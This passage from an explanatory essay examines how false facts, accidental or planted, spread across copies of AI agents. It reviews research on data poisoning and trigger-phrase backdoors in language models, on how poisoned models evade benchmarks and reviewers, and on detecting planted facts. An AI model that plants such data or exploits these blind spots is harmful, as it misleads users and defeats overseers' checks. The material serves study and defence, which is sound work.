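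The reviewer should have information that the agent lacked. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research in which AI judges without a reference answer tended to accept wrong answers, and points out that averaging several judges can't remove an error they share. For the booking, a short program with a time-zone database would be a better second reviewer than another large model. If the reviewer has to be a model, the overseer could ask it to look up Kathmandu's offset without showing it the agent's value, so that it can't just accept a plausible number. However, a reviewer with less context may misunderstand the task.

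Human attention is limited, and overseers can direct it in two ways. One is to check the most suspicious claims. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two models had both accepted. Depending on the dataset, 31–48% of the claims it ranked in the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5–18% of claims picked at random. But the detector ranked claims much less accurately on unfamiliar datasets, and it may rank false claims that the models accept with high confidence near the bottom.

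The other way is to check the facts that matter most. ReasonDiag has filters that pick out the steps that many others depend on or that contribute most to the final answer. Suppose an agent uses one offset for forty bookings, with a 1% chance of having it wrong, and a room number for a single meeting, with a 10% chance of having it wrong. The offset would spoil 0.4 meetings on average and the room number 0.1, so the manager should check the offset first, even though it is ten times less likely to be wrong.

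It also helps to check a random sample of approved facts, including ones that look safe and unimportant. If a person looks up 200 and finds four false, about 2% of all approved facts are probably false, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 5%. Without such a sample, an overseer can't tell whether there are no alarms because the agent's facts are right or because the reviewers believe the same false ones.

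## Could false facts, accidental or planted, cause large-scale harm?

A false fact that gets past every reviewer usually spoils one task. To cause large-scale harm, it would have to mislead many agents at once, which could happen like this:

1. A model stores a false fact and recalls it the same way nearly every time.
2. Thousands of organisations run copies of that model as agents, and many of their tasks depend on the fact.
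3. The agents don't look the fact up, and nothing they see leads them to drop it.
4. They do something that is hard to reverse before anyone notices the mistake.

Suppose a storage service used to keep deleted files for 30 days but recently cut this to 7. A model trained before the change still has the 30-day figure. A thousand companies use agents based on this model to clear out old files, and each agent deletes freely because its plan relies on staff having a month to recover anything they need. Staff who look for a deleted file in the third week can't recover it.

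Even a rare error can be dangerous in this way. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of having the storage period wrong, while each agent independently has a 2% chance of deleting something important through an ordinary slip, and data-recovery firms can help 50 companies at a time.

| | Independent slips | One shared false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given company suffers | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of companies affected | 20 | 1 |
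| Chance that more than 50 suffer at once | Under 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The slips harm 20 times as many companies on average, but only the shared error has a realistic chance of overwhelming the recovery firms. Agents also rely on many facts. If 200 facts like this one each have an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18%. Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using models from several developers would help.

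### Do copies of a model fail in the same way?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent a model's errors are. They typically gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The team calls variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

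Hägele and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all became more incoherent on questions that made them reason for longer. Longer attempts at a single question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

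This is somewhat reassuring, because copies that fail in different ways don't all fail together. But recalling a single fact takes little reasoning, and larger Qwen3 models made *more* consistent errors on questions that needed little reasoning.

Bias also matters more as the number of copies grows. If the harm depends on the average result of $N$ independent copies, the error becomes

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{N}$$

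If 80% of one copy's error is variance and the rest is bias, the variance almost cancels out across 1,000 copies, and bias makes up over 99% of the remaining error. Tests of o4-mini showed the start of this pattern. Averaging up to 32 of its answers steadily reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues associate bias, meaning consistent error, with misaligned goals. A model with a good goal and a false stored fact would also make consistent errors, so bias alone isn't enough to distinguish a misaligned goal from a false fact.

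### Planting a false fact on purpose

Someone who can influence the training data could try to create a shared error deliberately, which is called *data poisoning*. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this by replacing 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular public training dataset, with medical misinformation.

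In one version, the false text was 2,000 articles about vaccines in a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to the study, as quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. The phrase "the whole thing becomes compromised" in that article's headline greatly exaggerates a 4.8% rise. Still, a rise of that size could hurt many people if the model answered millions of medical questions.

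The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. A broad exam has few questions about any one subject, so a model can score well even if someone has planted a particular false fact in it. Direct edits to a model's weights can be just as hard to spot. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could insert false biomedical facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks.

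Alber and colleagues had more success with a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their program compared the models' output with the graph and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Judging by the published scores, about 80% of its flags were right. The program runs in near real time on ordinary computers, according to NYU Langone, the team's hospital. The check works because its information doesn't come from the model, but it can't judge claims about topics the graph doesn't cover.

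#### Why a trigger is easier to plant than a belief

Poisoning a model may take very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using data that included some documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

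An attacker therefore may not need to control any fixed share of the training data. But a false belief may be harder to plant than a trigger. The trigger phrase presumably appears nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas every accurate document about a vaccine could weaken a false claim about it. A false belief can also affect answers to ordinary questions, while a trigger does nothing until somebody uses it.

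Sutradhar and Roger tested how many documents it takes to make a model believe something false. They trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each one. The model expressed the false belief 8% of the time with one document per fact and 28% with 100, but using 500 raised the rate only to 32%.

#### From a web comment to a model

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether claims posted in public comment sections would end up in a model's training data. They simulated the comments rather than posting them on real sites, then ran the pages through the filters of one open dataset. About 0.13% of all pages would carry a planted comment into the training data. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the same dataset. Other developers' filters may let through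 more or less.

The team then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included planted text favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the models preferred the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. Further training on example conversations shrank the effect to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest.

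Large models are not necessarily safe. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger ones learned harmful behaviour more easily. Both this result and that of Graf and colleagues could be right, because Graf and colleagues poisoned the original training, while this study poisoned the later finetuning. A preference for Boeing is also vaguer than a factual belief, so neither study settles how well a planted fact would survive in a leading model.

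### From a false answer to a bad decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, followed planted facts into decisions. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching models on the true versions. The models then took part in a guessing game:

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one.
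2. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.
3. A simple program picks the city that best fits the answers. It can cope with one wrong answer.

After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the planted capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, the program picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models. As with narrow edits, the models had learned the false fact but didn't reliably use it.

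Those figures understate the total damage. Accuracy in the game fell for all eight models, with the largest drop, 26.4 points, for Gemma-2-9B. Only 10.3 of those points came from extra picks of the planted capital. The rest came from picks of other cities, because a mixture of answers that fit Paris and answers that fit Berlin can point to Madrid. An investigator who saw Madrid would have little reason to suspect a false belief about Berlin.

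The problem again barely showed up on a general benchmark. A model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points lower on MMLU's exam questions than an otherwise identical model trained on true ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

Correcting a false fact didn't always fix the decisions that depended on it. In a test on a single model, the team replaced the true capitals with false ones in training, then retrained the model on the true ones. The model again preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking at random. A model that had never learned the false capitals reached 88.4% after the same retraining. The loss was far smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, and the main result rests on three runs, so it may not be typical. Still, it suggests that a developer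 who corrects a false fact should also test tasks that depend on it.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of them.

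### False facts as a safeguard

Some researchers have considered planting false facts about dangerous biology in a model, which should make it less useful to someone who wants to start an outbreak. This would be most valuable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), after first trying to leave the knowledge out. They removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models knew little about the subject but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to teach them the missing material.

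The team expected false information to strengthen this protection because Anthropic researchers had reported success in a small demonstration. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the relevant documents in two ways, one with errors a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with radical changes. Neither version clearly improved on filtering. The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to relearn the subject, but they often raised scores on the test of dangerous knowledge.

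Learning false biology shouldn't teach a model correct biology, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that reading about the subject at all helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately failed to create a coherent false belief. Slocum's team had more success with documents that all drew on one detailed description of a false world, so planting false facts as a defense might work if done more carefully.

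If it did work, it would probably harm legitimate reasoning. A false law of gravity changed a model's estimates about exoplanets, and false virology could similarly mislead someone developing a vaccine. Developers could try to choose facts that only an attacker would need, but much of this knowledge is useful for both medicine and weapons. They would also be deliberately giving every copy of a model the same false belief.

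Filtering seems to fail more safely than planting falsehoods. A model that never learned a fact has some chance of abstaining, and the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included the relevant paper's abstract. An attacker who can supply the paper could exploit this, but it would also let a developer give trusted scientists access to a database. A planted falsehood does the most harm to people who don't check it, and a determined attacker may well check more carefully than a busy doctor.

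### Can anyone tell that a fact was planted?

Planting a fact can leave detectable traces inside a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after finetuning. They ran both versions on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their internal states over the first few tokens. They then translated this difference into words, or magnified it and added it to the finetuned model's internal states as it wrote. When they added it to a model with planted facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began explaining how to bake a cake.

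The team tested 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had planted false facts. GPT-5 identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases when it had these clues and could send the model five prompts. Without the clues, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. Even with the clues, it worked out most of the specifics in only about 30% of cases. The traces therefore often reveal that someone trained a model on baking, for example, but not which claim about baking is false.

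The likely cause is overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model learns to favour that subject all the time. Mixing in ordinary web text weakened the traces considerably, even with only one ordinary document for every ten planted ones. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. But hiding a planted fact this way can also weaken the model's belief in it, as happened most noticeably in Llama 3.2 1B.

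The method could catch a careless attacker who finetunes a public model, since the original model is available for comparison. It helps much less with false facts from the original training, whether accidental or planted. A model learns those along with everything else, so no earlier version has all the same knowledge without the false fact.

### Reasons to expect less harm

False beliefs usually make agents worse at their jobs. An agent that misremembers a command gets an error message, and one that misremembers a price may have its payment fail. Causing a disaster often takes a long series of successful steps, and an agent with badly wrong beliefs about the world is less likely to complete them. An agent with a harmful goal and accurate beliefs is more worrying, because it could adapt when a step failed.

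Shared errors can also be easier to discover. Suppose that each of 1,000 affected companies has a 1% chance per day of noticing the problem. The chance that at least one of them notices on the first day is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%$$

That company could warn the others, and the developer could add the correct fact to the instructions that every copy receives, whereas no single correction would fix a thousand unrelated mistakes.

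But this depends on the damage being visible. In the storage example, nobody notices until they need a file that disappeared more than a week ago, and by then the agents may have deleted years of records. A slightly wrong safety limit or a medical recommendation with slow side effects could go unnoticed for much longer. Such facts are probably a small minority of those that models get wrong, but they are the most important to look up.

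Reported incidents so far provide little evidence that false facts cause large-scale harm. The agent incidents reported in 2026 appear to have involved goals, permissions and access more than misremembered facts. None of the studies above describes a real accident traced to false recall.

Two older cases are similar but seem to have causes other than wrongly remembered facts. In 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers, but Tian and Rizoiu note that the problem was Alexa's choice of online sources. Tangermann mentions a New York Times report that software for drafting doctors' replies to patients regularly made up details about the patients' conditions. A model's weights wouldn't normally contain a patient's medical history, so the software seems to have invented the details to fill a gap.

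The lack of cases is fairly weak evidence, because even people who study a failed run often miss where a wrong assumption first came in. Break-ins and deleted databases also attract attention, while a wrong default setting that costs each of 1,000 companies a little money may go unreported.

To find such cases, investigators would have to list the premises behind a harmful action and work out where the agent got each one. If a false premise seems to have come from memory, they could ask the same model about it in several fresh conversations. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it is probably giving it to other users too, and the developer should warn them.
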